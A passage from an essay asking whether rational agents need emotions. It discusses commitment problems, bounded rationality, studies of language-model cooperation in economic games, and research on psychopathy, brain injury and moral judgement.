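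This fits better with Sutskever's later suggestion in the interview that emotions may *modulate* the human value function in a way that evolution has built in. He also said that hunger, which he wasn't sure was an emotion, is a poor guide where food is plentiful, and that people's sense of how they are doing is generally reliable, except in addiction. In such cases the estimate may still be accurate. A drinker may correctly predict how much relief the next glass will bring and still be ruined by it, because relief is the wrong thing to pursue. So even if emotions are a value function, the rewards they track may not be worth having.

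### Does the agent have to feel anything?

These accounts show at most that a limited agent needs something to interrupt it, direct its attention and estimate how well it is doing, not that it has to feel anything. A smoke alarm, for example, can interrupt people without feeling fear. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes a neural network trained to choose which calculations to carry out before acting. Its choices were consistent with where people direct their eyes, and the paper explains how it makes them without supposing that it feels anything. One could call an internal state that does such a job a functional emotion, meaning that it affects behaviour as an emotion would, without claiming that it is felt.

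A defender of feeling can reply that feeling may be what guides human action. A man can know for years that he should see a dentist, but a toothache makes him call one. Majeed's account supports this reply, because he thinks emotions present things as good or bad *by* feeling good or bad. If he is right, someone who lost the feeling would also lose the guidance, and knowing this wouldn't give her another mechanism.

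Simon's account supports the reply less well. He set feelings aside but assumed that they come from bodily arousal, which the interruption causes. The feeling would then arrive too late to cause the interruption, though it might help keep the person's attention on the new goal. *The intentionality of emotions and the possibility of unconscious emotions* argues that even unconscious emotions make things salient. So even in people, some of this interrupting and directing of attention may happen without feeling, and how much is an empirical question.

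### The ideal agent and the best one anyone can build

An ideal agent with unlimited computing power would need none of these devices. It could compare all million sequences at once, weigh every goal at every moment, and check every fact for relevance. It would still be uncertain where it lacked knowledge, but it could work out the best choice from the evidence it had. Sutskever thinks that anything a value function makes possible is also possible without one, only more slowly. The delay wouldn't matter to an agent with unlimited time, but it could kill a pedestrian in front of a bus.

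The need for shortcuts is therefore a reason not to tell people to imitate a perfectly rational agent, though it isn't evidence that such an agent would need emotion. A person who tried to consider everything would do worse than one who trusted a reasonably good hunch, and would also be less rational by the standard of resource rationality.

Lieder and Griffiths draw on bounded optimality, a standard from AI research for agents that someone could actually build. A program meets this standard if no other program that the same machine could run would do better. The best program therefore depends on the machine. For a human brain, the best attainable way of thinking may rely heavily on feelings, because the brain evolved to use them to raise alarms and make estimates. A computer might do these jobs best without feeling anything, but it would still need to do them as long as its time and memory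 were limited.

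## When anger, guilt or loyalty does better than calculation

An agent with unlimited computing power would not need emotions as shortcuts, but it might still do badly in its dealings with other people, because they can predict what a calculating agent will do. Pfister and Böhm argue in *The multiplicity of emotions* that one function of emotion is to generate commitment in morally and socially significant decisions.

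Suppose a woman's car breaks down in the desert. She has no cash on her, but she promises a passing driver $100 if he takes her to town. Once they arrive, she will be better off keeping the money if she cares only about her own interests and never expects to see him again. A driver who knows that she decides each case this way will leave her where she is, although both would have gained if she could have committed herself to paying. Threats fail for the same reason when carrying them out would leave the person making them worse off.

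This is the commitment problem, where "commitment" means binding oneself in advance. Sen used the word for acting on a reason that doesn't depend on one's own welfare. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about threats and deterrence between 1956 and 1960, but *Credible Threats* (2025) points out that he assumed either that people could bind themselves or that others would believe them.

Another economist, Robert Frank, argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions bind people to their commitments. As Collins (2012) explains the theory in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt stops people from cheating when calculation favours it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when doing so does them more harm than good. If the driver can see that the woman would feel terrible about cheating him, he can safely give her the lift. Loyalty could work similarly. Two friends who want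 to open a restaurant will hesitate to put in their savings if each knows that the other would leave for a slightly better offer.

### What a bad temper is worth

Suppose a man owns a $200 briefcase. If someone steals it, he can get it back by going to court, but he will lose $300 in earnings. A calm owner who cares only about money would let the case go. A thief who knows this will take it, and the owner will lose $200. A hot-tempered owner would go to court whatever it cost him, so a thief who knows about his temper will leave the briefcase alone, and the owner will lose nothing.

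Some thieves won't recognise his temper, however. Let p be the probability that a thief does. Otherwise the thief takes the briefcase, and the owner gets it back at a cost of $300:

expected loss with a temper = 300(1 − p)

The calm owner always loses $200, so a hot temper saves money on average if p is greater than one third. The hot-tempered owner loses an average of $150 if half of all thieves recognise his temper, but $225 if only a quarter do.

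His temper helps him only before the theft, because once the briefcase is gone, going to court leaves him $100 worse off than doing nothing. The calculation assumes that he wins in court. If he always lost, each theft would cost him $500, and the temper would pay only if p were above 0.6.

It also leaves out how a temper harms him in the rest of his life. According to Prospect, Frank's book opens with a massacre in the feud between two American families, the Hatfields and the McCoys. The killers took revenge they had no need to take, which led to revenge on them. Anger deters people who want to avoid trouble but may provoke those who are angry themselves.

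### If anyone can look angry

A calm owner could pretend to have a temper. If he were as convincing as a man with a real one, his expected loss would be 200(1 − p), because he wouldn't go to court when the bluff failed. Bluffing would then be cheaper than real anger unless thieves always believed the threat.

For Frank's theory to work, real anger must be more convincing than pretence. Suppose a bluff works with probability q. Real anger does better than bluffing only if:

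300(1 − p) < 200(1 − q), which means p > 1/3 + 2q/3

Real anger still has to work more than one third of the time if bluffs never work, but more than two thirds of the time if bluffs work half the time. Bluffers also make anger less effective for everyone else. If most of the men who shout at strangers would never go to court, thieves will learn to ignore shouting, and the man with a real temper will lose a day's pay every time someone robs him.

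Frank answers that emotions are hard to fake, since people would otherwise have stopped relying on them. Collins finds this unconvincing because many psychopaths appear trustworthy. A politician may also try to look less rational than he is. *Emotions*, a set of notes on behavioural economics, discusses Frank's idea alongside what Richard Nixon called his "Madman Theory". Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war.

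Some faking is compatible with the theory. Frank argues that honest people and cheats can coexist, because each group does better when it is rare. If nearly everyone is honest, nobody bothers to check and a cheat can prosper. A few honest people among many cheats go to great lengths to find each other, and they profit from trading among themselves.

Collins also thinks that calculation can sometimes replace emotion. A shopkeeper who wants customers to come back has a reason not to cheat them, even if she wouldn't feel guilty about it. She may need guilt only to correct her impatience, because, like many people, she gives too much weight to money she can make now. A perfectly patient shopkeeper wouldn't need it. But patience wouldn't help the woman in the desert, because she will never see the driver again.

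### Turning down free money

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a second player accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money and will never meet the proposer again should accept any offer above zero. A proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

Most people don't play this way. Proposers offer about 40 per cent of the money on average, according to an analysis of 37 studies cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). Responders reject offers below 20 per cent about half the time, though the rate varies between experiments and societies.

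This makes fairness profitable. A proposer who offers $20 out of $100 and faces a 50 per cent chance of rejection makes $40 on average. If he offers $50, the responder will almost certainly accept and he will make $50. But a responder who turns down $20 from a stranger simply loses $20. As with the briefcase, people benefit from being known as someone who would retaliate, even though retaliating costs them money.

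Anger is a natural explanation for these rejections, but a responder might instead calmly think it wrong to go along with unfair treatment. And patients with vmPFC damage reject low offers unusually often despite their dulled emotions.

### Can a rational agent bind itself?

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that people could solve the commitment problem by reasoning about what kind of person to be. He was interested in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two players start with 100 points each and decide at the same time whether to keep their points or give them away. Any points a player gives are doubled and go to the other player. You would earn:

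| | The other player gives | The other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You give | 200 | 0 |
| You keep | 300 | 100 |

You earn 100 more by keeping your points, whatever the other player does. But if both players keep their points, each ends up with 100, instead of the 200 each would have if both gave.

Gauthier argued that rational people would become "constrained maximisers", who keep mutually beneficial agreements in situations like this and otherwise do whatever serves them best. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes the argument roughly as follows:

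1. Purely self-interested people intend to break their promises whenever it pays.
2. Other people will realise this and exclude them from useful agreements.
3. It would be better still to seem trustworthy and cheat, but people are too "translucent" to hide their intentions reliably.
4. So it is in a person's interests to be trustworthy.
5. If it is in her interests to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
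6. So it is rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would be better for her.

Suppose everyone else is a constrained maximiser and gives only to people who seem likely to give in return. A cheat whom they spot with probability p earns 300 − 200p on average, while a trustworthy player whom everyone recognises earns 200. Cheating therefore earns less if people are translucent enough for others to spot more than half of all cheats.

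*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory is a version of constrained maximisation and that critics have devastated that idea. Parfit criticises step 5 by imagining two men on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. The first keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the second his slave. The second protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for the second man to refuse and die.

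Gauthier later said that it is rational to act on a disposition only if we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. Parfit changes the story to meet this condition. In his version, the disposition once saved the man's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. He only has to hand over a coconut and he will soon be free, but Gauthier's revised view still implies that he should refuse.

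Parfit thinks it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In a case he takes from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats won't work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but under its influence he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit denies that burning them is rational just because it was useful to be insane.

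This seems right, and it applies to the briefcase too. It may be rational to acquire a temper, but going to court still wastes $100. A person who always acted rationally could therefore do worse than one who didn't, and if she knew this, she would have a reason to change herself. But she needs other people to be sure of what she will do, and emotion is only one way to achieve that.

### Contracts and readable code

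A contract can solve the problem by changing the payoffs. If breaking her promise would cost the stranded woman $500 in court, she will pay the driver $100 even if she would feel no guilt about keeping it. But contracts require someone to enforce them, and drawing one up for a small favour would usually cost more than the favour is worth.

Computer programs might bind themselves by letting others read their code. A program could give away its points only if the other player's code is an exact copy of its own. Two copies would then give to each other, and a program written to cheat would get nothing from either. This works only if each program can check that the other is running the code it shows. Otherwise a cheat could show false code, just as a calm person can fake anger.

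*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) ran a related but less exact test. It gave nine large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, a score for how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Six never cooperated at 0 per cent similarity, cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated at 100 per cent.

These devices might make selfish agents keep agreements, but they may not give people all they want from morality. Some philosophers try to show that morality is rational even for perfectly selfish people, and infer that it must also be rational for people capable of affection. The philosopher Laurence Thomas objected to deriving morality from agents without affection. One problem is that selfish people have no reason to make an agreement with someone who has nothing to offer them. The father with dementia can't do much in return for his care. His daughter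 might agree to all the rules that selfish bargainers would accept and still think they leave out her main reason for looking after him.

### Do AI models cooperate less when they reason?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, with models that answer directly. Its title comes from a study by Rand and colleagues in which people who decided faster were more likely to cooperate, though researchers still dispute what this finding means.

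Li and Shirado used the prisoner's dilemma described above and five other games. In the public goods game, four players each start with 100 points and can contribute them to a shared pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. A player gets back only 50 of the 100 points she contributes, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200. The researchers ran each game 100 times per model.

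| Models (direct / reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma: direct | Prisoner's dilemma: reasoning | Public goods: direct | Public goods: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but the difference was large for OpenAI's and Google's models and small for Claude. DeepSeek V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, even without reasoning. The reasoning models also gave less in the dictator game, where a player decides how many of her 100 points to give a partner.

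The results for punishment were mixed. When one player took points from another, GPT-4o gave up points to punish the taker in 98 per cent of trials and o1 did so in 59 per cent. In the ultimatum game, the lowest offer GPT-4o would accept averaged 10 points out of 100, and o1's minimum was about 7. But the minimum for DeepSeek's reasoning model was about 22 points, and for the version without reasoning it was 10.

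Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. On average, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

A test on a single model is more informative than a comparison of two versions, which may differ in more than whether they reason. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o reason in 15 steps before a public goods game, its cooperation fell from 96 to 33 per cent. But in one shorter chain they describe, which GPT-4o generated itself, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which assumes that the model should look after itself.

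The farmer's formula, which gave her neighbour's gains a weight of w, can also be applied to these games. In the prisoner's dilemma, giving costs a player 100 points and earns the other 200, so a player should give if w is more than one half. In the public goods game, contributing costs a player 50 points and earns the others 150 in total, so a player should contribute if w is more than one third. A perfect reasoner who cared that much about the other players would always cooperate. If o1 reasoned correctly, it either gave other players' points little weight or took its task to be scoring as many points as possible.

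In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by telling six models to maximise their own points. In games played only once, the newer models almost always refused to cooperate, whether or not they reasoned. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. On a scale where 0 per cent is the payoff if nobody cooperates and 100 per cent is the payoff if everyone does, letting the models make binding contracts raised their average from 7 to 80 per cent, even though they were still trying to maximise their own points.

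Other experiments on newer models don't show that reasoning generally reduces cooperation. Affonso tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Knowing which company made a model was a better guide to how often it cooperated than knowing whether it reasoned. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without its thinking mode and 26.5 per cent with it. Cooperation fell over successive generations of OpenAI's small models and rose over those of Google's. Models that answer without reasoning don't always cooperate either. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), one such model cooperated 99 per cent of the time in one game when it was shown one past round, but 25 per cent when it was shown 80.

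de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents with computer-generated faces. The older, non-reasoning models cooperated between 43 and 57 per cent of the time, and the newer reasoning models between 52 and 57 per cent. The two groups also differed in training and size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

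The faces were a test of something like Frank's signals. A cooperative opponent looked happy when both players cooperated and regretful after exploiting the model, while a competitive one did the reverse. The older models cooperated 55 per cent of the time with the cooperative opponent and 44 per cent with the competitive one. The newer models showed no overall difference and relied mostly on what their opponents did, which is sensible because a face on a screen is easy to fake.

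de Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for a player whatever the other does. The reasoning models always cooperated, but the older models did so only about 60 per cent of the time. Some of the older models' choices therefore reflected confusion about the payoffs, which makes it risky to treat a high cooperation rate as a sign of generosity or social skill.

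The last round of the main game is a good test of whether a model cooperates only for future benefits, because the opponent can no longer retaliate. Against generous opponents, GPT-5.2 always defected in this round and Claude 4.6 always cooperated, although both are reasoning models. Affonso also found that Claude models often cooperated in the last round of his games. He suggests they may value cooperation for its own sake, but he can't rule out that they weren't inclined to work backwards from the end of the game.

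## Whether moral judgement depends on emotion

The claim that moral judgement depends on emotion could mean any of three things. Suppose a nurse sees a colleague take money from a sleeping patient's purse and thinks that this is wrong. Her anger may cause the judgement. Or she may judge calmly now, but could never have learned to judge if other people's distress hadn't upset her as a child. Or she may need emotion only to act on her judgement, and without it she would know that the theft was wrong but do nothing. Guilt, for example, can make people keep a promise that they would gain by breaking, but they may not need guilt to see that breaking it is wrong.

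Evidence for one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence for another. For example, someone who steals from patients without remorse may not know that stealing is wrong, or may know and not care.

### The argument from psychopathy

The best-known argument that reason is not enough concerns psychopaths. Shaun Nichols defends a version of it in *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002), and Jesse Prinz defends another in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). In outline, it goes like this:

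1. Psychopaths reason about as well as other people.
2. They have little empathy, and other people's distress hardly affects them.
3. They fail to grasp morality.
4. The best explanation of this failure is their lack of feeling, since their reasoning is normal.
5. So reason is not enough for moral judgement.

Nichols thinks that people judge acts by rules they have learned, and that their emotional response to suffering makes the rules against harm seem different from other rules. Prinz goes further and holds that to judge something wrong is to have a negative feeling towards it. On his view, a psychopath who calls stealing wrong is only reporting what other people think, much as an atheist can say which acts are sins.

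The philosopher Chris Zarpentine uses the argument to challenge Michael Smith's claim that fully rational people would come to want the same things. If some psychopaths are fully rational and still don't care about others, Smith is wrong. But Zarpentine also thinks it obvious that psychopaths make moral judgements. When Nichols described to students a killer who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care, most of them agreed that the killer really does understand that it is wrong.

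This makes the third step harder to defend. If psychopaths make correct moral judgements but ignore them, that is evidence that people need emotion to be motivated by moral judgements, but not to make them. The argument therefore needs evidence that psychopaths' judgements are abnormal.

### Telling moral rules from conventions

The evidence that Nichols and Prinz relied on came from James Blair, a psychologist who in 1995 gave psychopaths a test designed for children. Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that people taking the test judge whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that pulling hair is not. They treat the rule against talking as a convention and the rule against hair-pulling as a moral one.

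Blair tested ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, his participants were patients in psychiatric hospitals who were legally classed as having Psychopathic Disorder. The other offenders distinguished moral rules from conventional ones, but the psychopaths did not. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. The usual explanation, as Levy describes it, is that psychopaths do not empathise with people who are hurt, so they fail to see that suffering is a reason not to hurt someone, whatever the authorities say.

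But the mistake Blair's psychopaths usually made was to say that nothing on the list was acceptable, even with permission. This is surprising, because someone with no moral sense might be expected to say that hitting is fine if the teacher allows it. The psychopaths' answers look more like those of people who treat etiquette as morality, though Zarpentine concludes from the study that psychopaths see moral rules as a kind of etiquette. Blair suspected that they were trying to seem reformed, which a patient hoping for release has good reason to do.

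Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, changed the test by telling 109 imprisoned offenders how many of the acts belonged in each category, so that the strategy of calling everything a moral wrong would guarantee mistakes. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Some components of psychopathy did, and so did things unrelated to psychopathy, such as IQ. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

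This study is much larger than Blair's, and it seriously weakens the third step. But it may have measured knowledge of what other people think, and Prinz accepts that psychopaths have that knowledge. A later study of American online workers tried to separate such knowledge from personal judgement by asking some participants whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, the results suggest that psychopathy is related both to what people believe society condemns and to their own standards.

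### How different are psychopaths' judgements?

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined the results of 23 studies with 4,376 participants. In some studies, participants said whether they would harm one person to save several. In others, they said which reasons mattered most in a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. None of the studies used Blair's test.

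The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so differences in psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.16 for decisions about harming one person to save several, and a statistically non-significant 0.10 for reasoning about dilemmas. It was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that even 0.14 may be too high.

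These unusual judgements may not be worse. The researchers counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of abnormal judgement, but a utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever produces the most welfare overall, would often call it right. The results on people's reasons are easier to interpret. On one common test, people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to universal principles such as human rights (a correlation of −0.22) and slightly more to self-interest (0.11). A separate analysis of what people consider relevant to morality found that those with more psychopathic traits also gave less weight to harm (−0.26).

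About nine in ten of the participants were students or members of the public, most of whom had rated their own personalities, so the analysis is weak evidence about people as callous as Blair's patients. Marshall and colleagues found no difference between types of sample, but they had few offenders to compare. Opposite effects may also cancel out in the average, since *Rational, emotional, or both* reports that different components of psychopathy were associated with opposing moral decisions.

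These findings fit the view that psychopaths know the difference between right and wrong but don't care about it. Maaike Cima and colleagues reached that conclusion in 2010, after psychopathic offenders gave much the same answers to dilemmas as other offenders and healthy people. Similarly, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues found in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) that French students with more psychopathic traits differed from the rest in what they said they would do, but not in what they said was acceptable.

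Psychopaths may simply have learned the expected answers. Marshall and colleagues quote an old description of them as people who "know the words, but not the music". Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, think that the standard dilemmas miss the problem because people can answer them from general principles. When they asked instead about acts that would frighten someone, psychopathic traits made more difference to the answers. This leaves room for a limited version of the third step, on which psychopaths understand that violence is wrong but have trouble seeing what is wrong with a threat that causes no physical harm.

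### Do psychopaths reason well?

Heidi Maibom disputes the argument's first premise. In *Moral Unreason* (2005), she argues that psychopaths are bad at practical reasoning, even if their IQs are normal. They make plans and abandon them, neglect what their own goals require, and fail to change course when something stops working.

In a 1987 experiment by Joseph Newman and colleagues, offenders turned over cards for money. Nearly every card won at first, but the chance of winning fell steadily, and the players could stop whenever they liked. Psychopaths kept playing for much longer than other offenders and lost more money. They did better when the researchers made them pause after each card, so they may have had trouble attending to losses while pursuing a reward.

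Maibom thinks a Kantian should expect such people to have trouble with morality. A person has to work out what a plan depends on to find out whether everyone could act on it. Someone who doesn't notice that his own plans are failing will be poor at noticing that a false promise works only because other people keep theirs.

Poor practical reasoning doesn't seem to explain why psychopaths care so little about others, because many people reason badly about their own lives without being callous. A compulsive gambler may keep playing a losing game and feel terrible about what he is doing to his family. But Maibom can defend rationalism without explaining psychopaths' callousness. The argument from psychopathy requires people whose reasoning is intact, so if psychopaths' reasoning is impaired, they can't show that reason is insufficient.

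A sentimentalist might reply that psychopaths reason badly *because* they feel so little, as Damasio said of Elliot. That may be true, but the argument still fails because it depends on psychopaths having impaired emotion and intact reasoning.

### Conscience in autistic people

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett points out that many autistic people have difficulty with empathy but are conscientious, sometimes more so than the people around them. Some describe working out explicitly how to treat others because they can't rely on sensing what others feel. If a lack of empathy made moral concern impossible, she argues, conscientious autistic people would be as indifferent as psychopaths. She thinks they are moved by a concern to do what there is reason to do, as Kant said a moral agent should be.

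Blair found some support for this in 1996, when he gave his test to autistic children. Even those who had trouble working out what other people believed could distinguish moral rules from conventions.

What Kennett's examples show depends on which kind of empathy is missing. The autistic people in them often had trouble with cognitive empathy, which later researchers measured separately from concern for others. In *Who Cares?* (2007), Kimberley Rogers and colleagues found that adults with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis on the autism spectrum, scored lower than other adults on taking another person's point of view. But they reported just as much concern for people in trouble, and more distress of their own.

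In *Feeling, Caring, Knowing* (2010), Alice Jones and colleagues compared autistic boys with boys who had psychopathic tendencies. The autistic boys had difficulty working out what others were thinking but cared about how victims felt. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what others were thinking but cared less about victims' feelings.

This undermines Kennett's example as a case of conscience without feeling. An autistic woman who doesn't notice that a friend is upset, and is horrified when she finds out, has plenty of concern for her friend. The example still shows that a person can be conscientious without being good at reading other people. Kennett also has a reasonable point that while the woman can't tell what her friend feels, she has to rely on rules and reasoning to treat her friend well, and she may do this reliably.

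A better test of Kennett's view would involve people who have little emotional concern but are conscientious anyway. Some people, autistic or not, have alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings. According to *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, people with more of this trait feel less concern for others and are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. But this doesn't show whether they keep their promises or look after their parents, which is the sort of evidence Kennett would need.

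### Sacrificing one to save five

Studies of brain injury avoid some of these problems because patients with damage to the vmPFC usually grew up with normal emotions. Researchers can ask whether their moral judgements change when the damage weakens those emotions.

Much of this research uses two imaginary cases. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can save them by turning it onto a track where it will kill one person. Most people think this is acceptable. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think this is wrong, although it also kills one person to save five.

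Joshua Greene explains the difference with a dual-process theory. The thought of pushing someone to his death produces a quick emotional reaction against it, while people use slower, more deliberate reasoning to compare the number of lives at stake. The thought of turning the trolley produces a weaker reaction, so people decide by the number of lives. In a 2001 brain-scanning study, Greene and colleagues found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered "personal" cases like the footbridge. Greene concludes that it is irrational to disapprove of pushing the man, because doing so ignores the consequences.

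If he is right about the mechanism, people with dulled emotions should be more willing to push. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young et al., 2007) tested this with six patients with vmPFC damage, 12 people with damage to other parts of the brain and 12 healthy people. A clinician who did not know the study's purpose rated empathy as severely impaired in five of the vmPFC patients and moderately impaired in the sixth.

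The patients gave normal answers to cases like turning the trolley and to cases where the harm was plainly selfish. All of them, for example, refused to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of looking after it. They differed on personal cases that divide ordinary people, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. In these cases, the odds that a patient would agree to the harm were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person. If healthy people were evenly split on a case, about 82 per cent of the patients would agree. The exact figure is very uncertain because there were only six patients, but a larger share of them than of either comparison group agreed in all 13 of these cases.

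Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving them, but lacked the emotional reaction that would normally have held them back when the rules conflicted.

### What does a "utilitarian" answer show?

Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that these cases measure what Greene and Koenigs think they do. In *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias* (2008), Kahane and Shackel asked five moral philosophers to sort the cases. The philosophers thought that fewer than half of the moral cases posed a choice between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian option. Only eight of the 13 cases that had divided ordinary people clearly posed that choice.

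In their reply, Koenigs and colleagues sorted their results by the philosophers' categories. The patients still stood out, and only where harming someone would bring about a better result overall:

| Type of case | vmPFC patients who agreed | Healthy people | Other brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm for the greater good | 71% | 51% | 49% |
| Harm for one's own benefit | 6% | 2% | 10% |

This answers the complaint about sorting, but Kahane's deeper objection is that a person might agree to push the man because she cares equally about all six lives, or because killing him doesn't bother her much. In a 2015 paper, Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues reported that people who chose to sacrifice one person were no more generous or concerned for humanity as a whole, and often had more psychopathic and egoistic attitudes. The link with psychopathy was inconsistent, though. Marshall and colleagues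 give correlations ranging from −0.33 to 0.29 across the paper's four samples.

Kahane also denies that emotion is tied to rule-based judgements and calculation to utilitarian ones. Most people think it is fine to tell a harmless lie to spare someone pain. This utilitarian answer comes easily, while the strict rule against lying takes effort to accept. He thinks Greene has confused the difference between utilitarian and rule-based judgements with the difference between counterintuitive and intuitive ones.

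This seems a good objection to the idea that people become better utilitarians when they feel less, but it does not undermine the claim that emotion helps to cause some moral judgements. Both men can agree that a horror of killing stops people from pushing. Later work supports that claim. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people whose skin conductance rises more while they consider these cases are less likely to endorse the harm, and that vmPFC patients show no such response before they endorse it. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory. These patients were more emotionally aroused than other people and more often refused to harm anyone.

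Koenigs and colleagues asked "Would you ...?" rather than whether the act was right. The French students' responses show that people can answer these two questions differently, so the patients may have judged the act as wrong as anyone else did but been less reluctant to say they would do it. If so, the study is evidence about what motivates people rather than how they judge.

### Patients who refuse free money

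Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, had vmPFC patients play the ultimatum game, in which a player who rejects an offer gets nothing. The patients responded to 22 proposers, each dividing $10, and rejected offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than healthy people or people with other brain injuries did. This does not fit the view that the patients set their feelings aside and reason only about the numbers.

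Koenigs and colleagues try to reconcile the two results by saying that vmPFC patients have little compassion or guilt but can be short-tempered when provoked. The dilemmas call for concern about imaginary strangers, whereas a mean offer is a personal insult. This is plausible, since families often report both coldness and irritability after such injuries, but it means that the patients' emotions are disordered and not simply weak. *The role of social cognition in decision making* adds that the players were dividing real money, while nobody had to act on an answer about a trolley.

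Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino, in *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, tested whether the patients rejected low offers for a reason other than temper, namely that money they would receive later, shown only as a number on a screen, meant little to them. Seven patients played for €10 at a time. In one version, the offer appeared on the screen as usual. In another, the proposer also handed over an envelope with the cash inside, which the patient could keep by accepting.

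The patients rejected more unfair offers than other people when the money was shown only as a number, but not when it was cash in the envelope. A bad temper would not easily explain this, because an offer of two euros out of ten is just as insulting in cash. Unlike the other participants, the patients also treated unfair offers from a computer and from a person alike. Moretti and colleagues conclude that the vmPFC values abstract and future outcomes and takes account of who is responsible for them.

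On this explanation, the patients have trouble giving due weight to things that aren't in front of them. This can't by itself explain their judgements about the dilemmas, because the five people on the track are as imaginary as the man on the bridge. But it fits another finding. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that vmPFC patients judge acts mainly by their outcomes and neglect what the person intended. For instance, they may see little wrong with a poisoning that fails. A perfect reasoner would not overlook an attempted murder, and few utilitarians would, since people who try to poison others are dangerous.

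Greene's view has also changed. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, describe a later theory he developed with Amitai Shenhav, in which the vmPFC combines different considerations into an overall judgement. If that is right, the injury impairs the process by which people weigh emotion and reason together, rather than removing emotion and leaving them to judge by reason alone.

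### Does disgust make people harsher?

Researchers have also tested whether emotion causes moral judgements by making people feel an emotion unrelated to what they are judging. In a 2005 experiment that Koenigs and colleagues cite as support, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust whenever they read a particular word. The participants then judged misdeeds more harshly if the description contained that word. Other researchers tried bad smells, bitter drinks and dirty desks, often with similar results.

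In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015), Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies of whether disgust from an unrelated source makes moral judgements harsher. On average, it made them harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, a very small amount. When they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect disappeared (−0.01).

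This is evidence against the idea that any passing feeling can sway a moral judgement. It is weaker evidence against the sentimentalist view that people judge theft wrong because they are angry *about the theft*. A bad smell in the room isn't part of that anger, and people may be quite good at telling the two apart. The experiments can't show whether anger at the theft causes the judgement or follows from it, because researchers can't produce that anger without first getting people to think about the theft.

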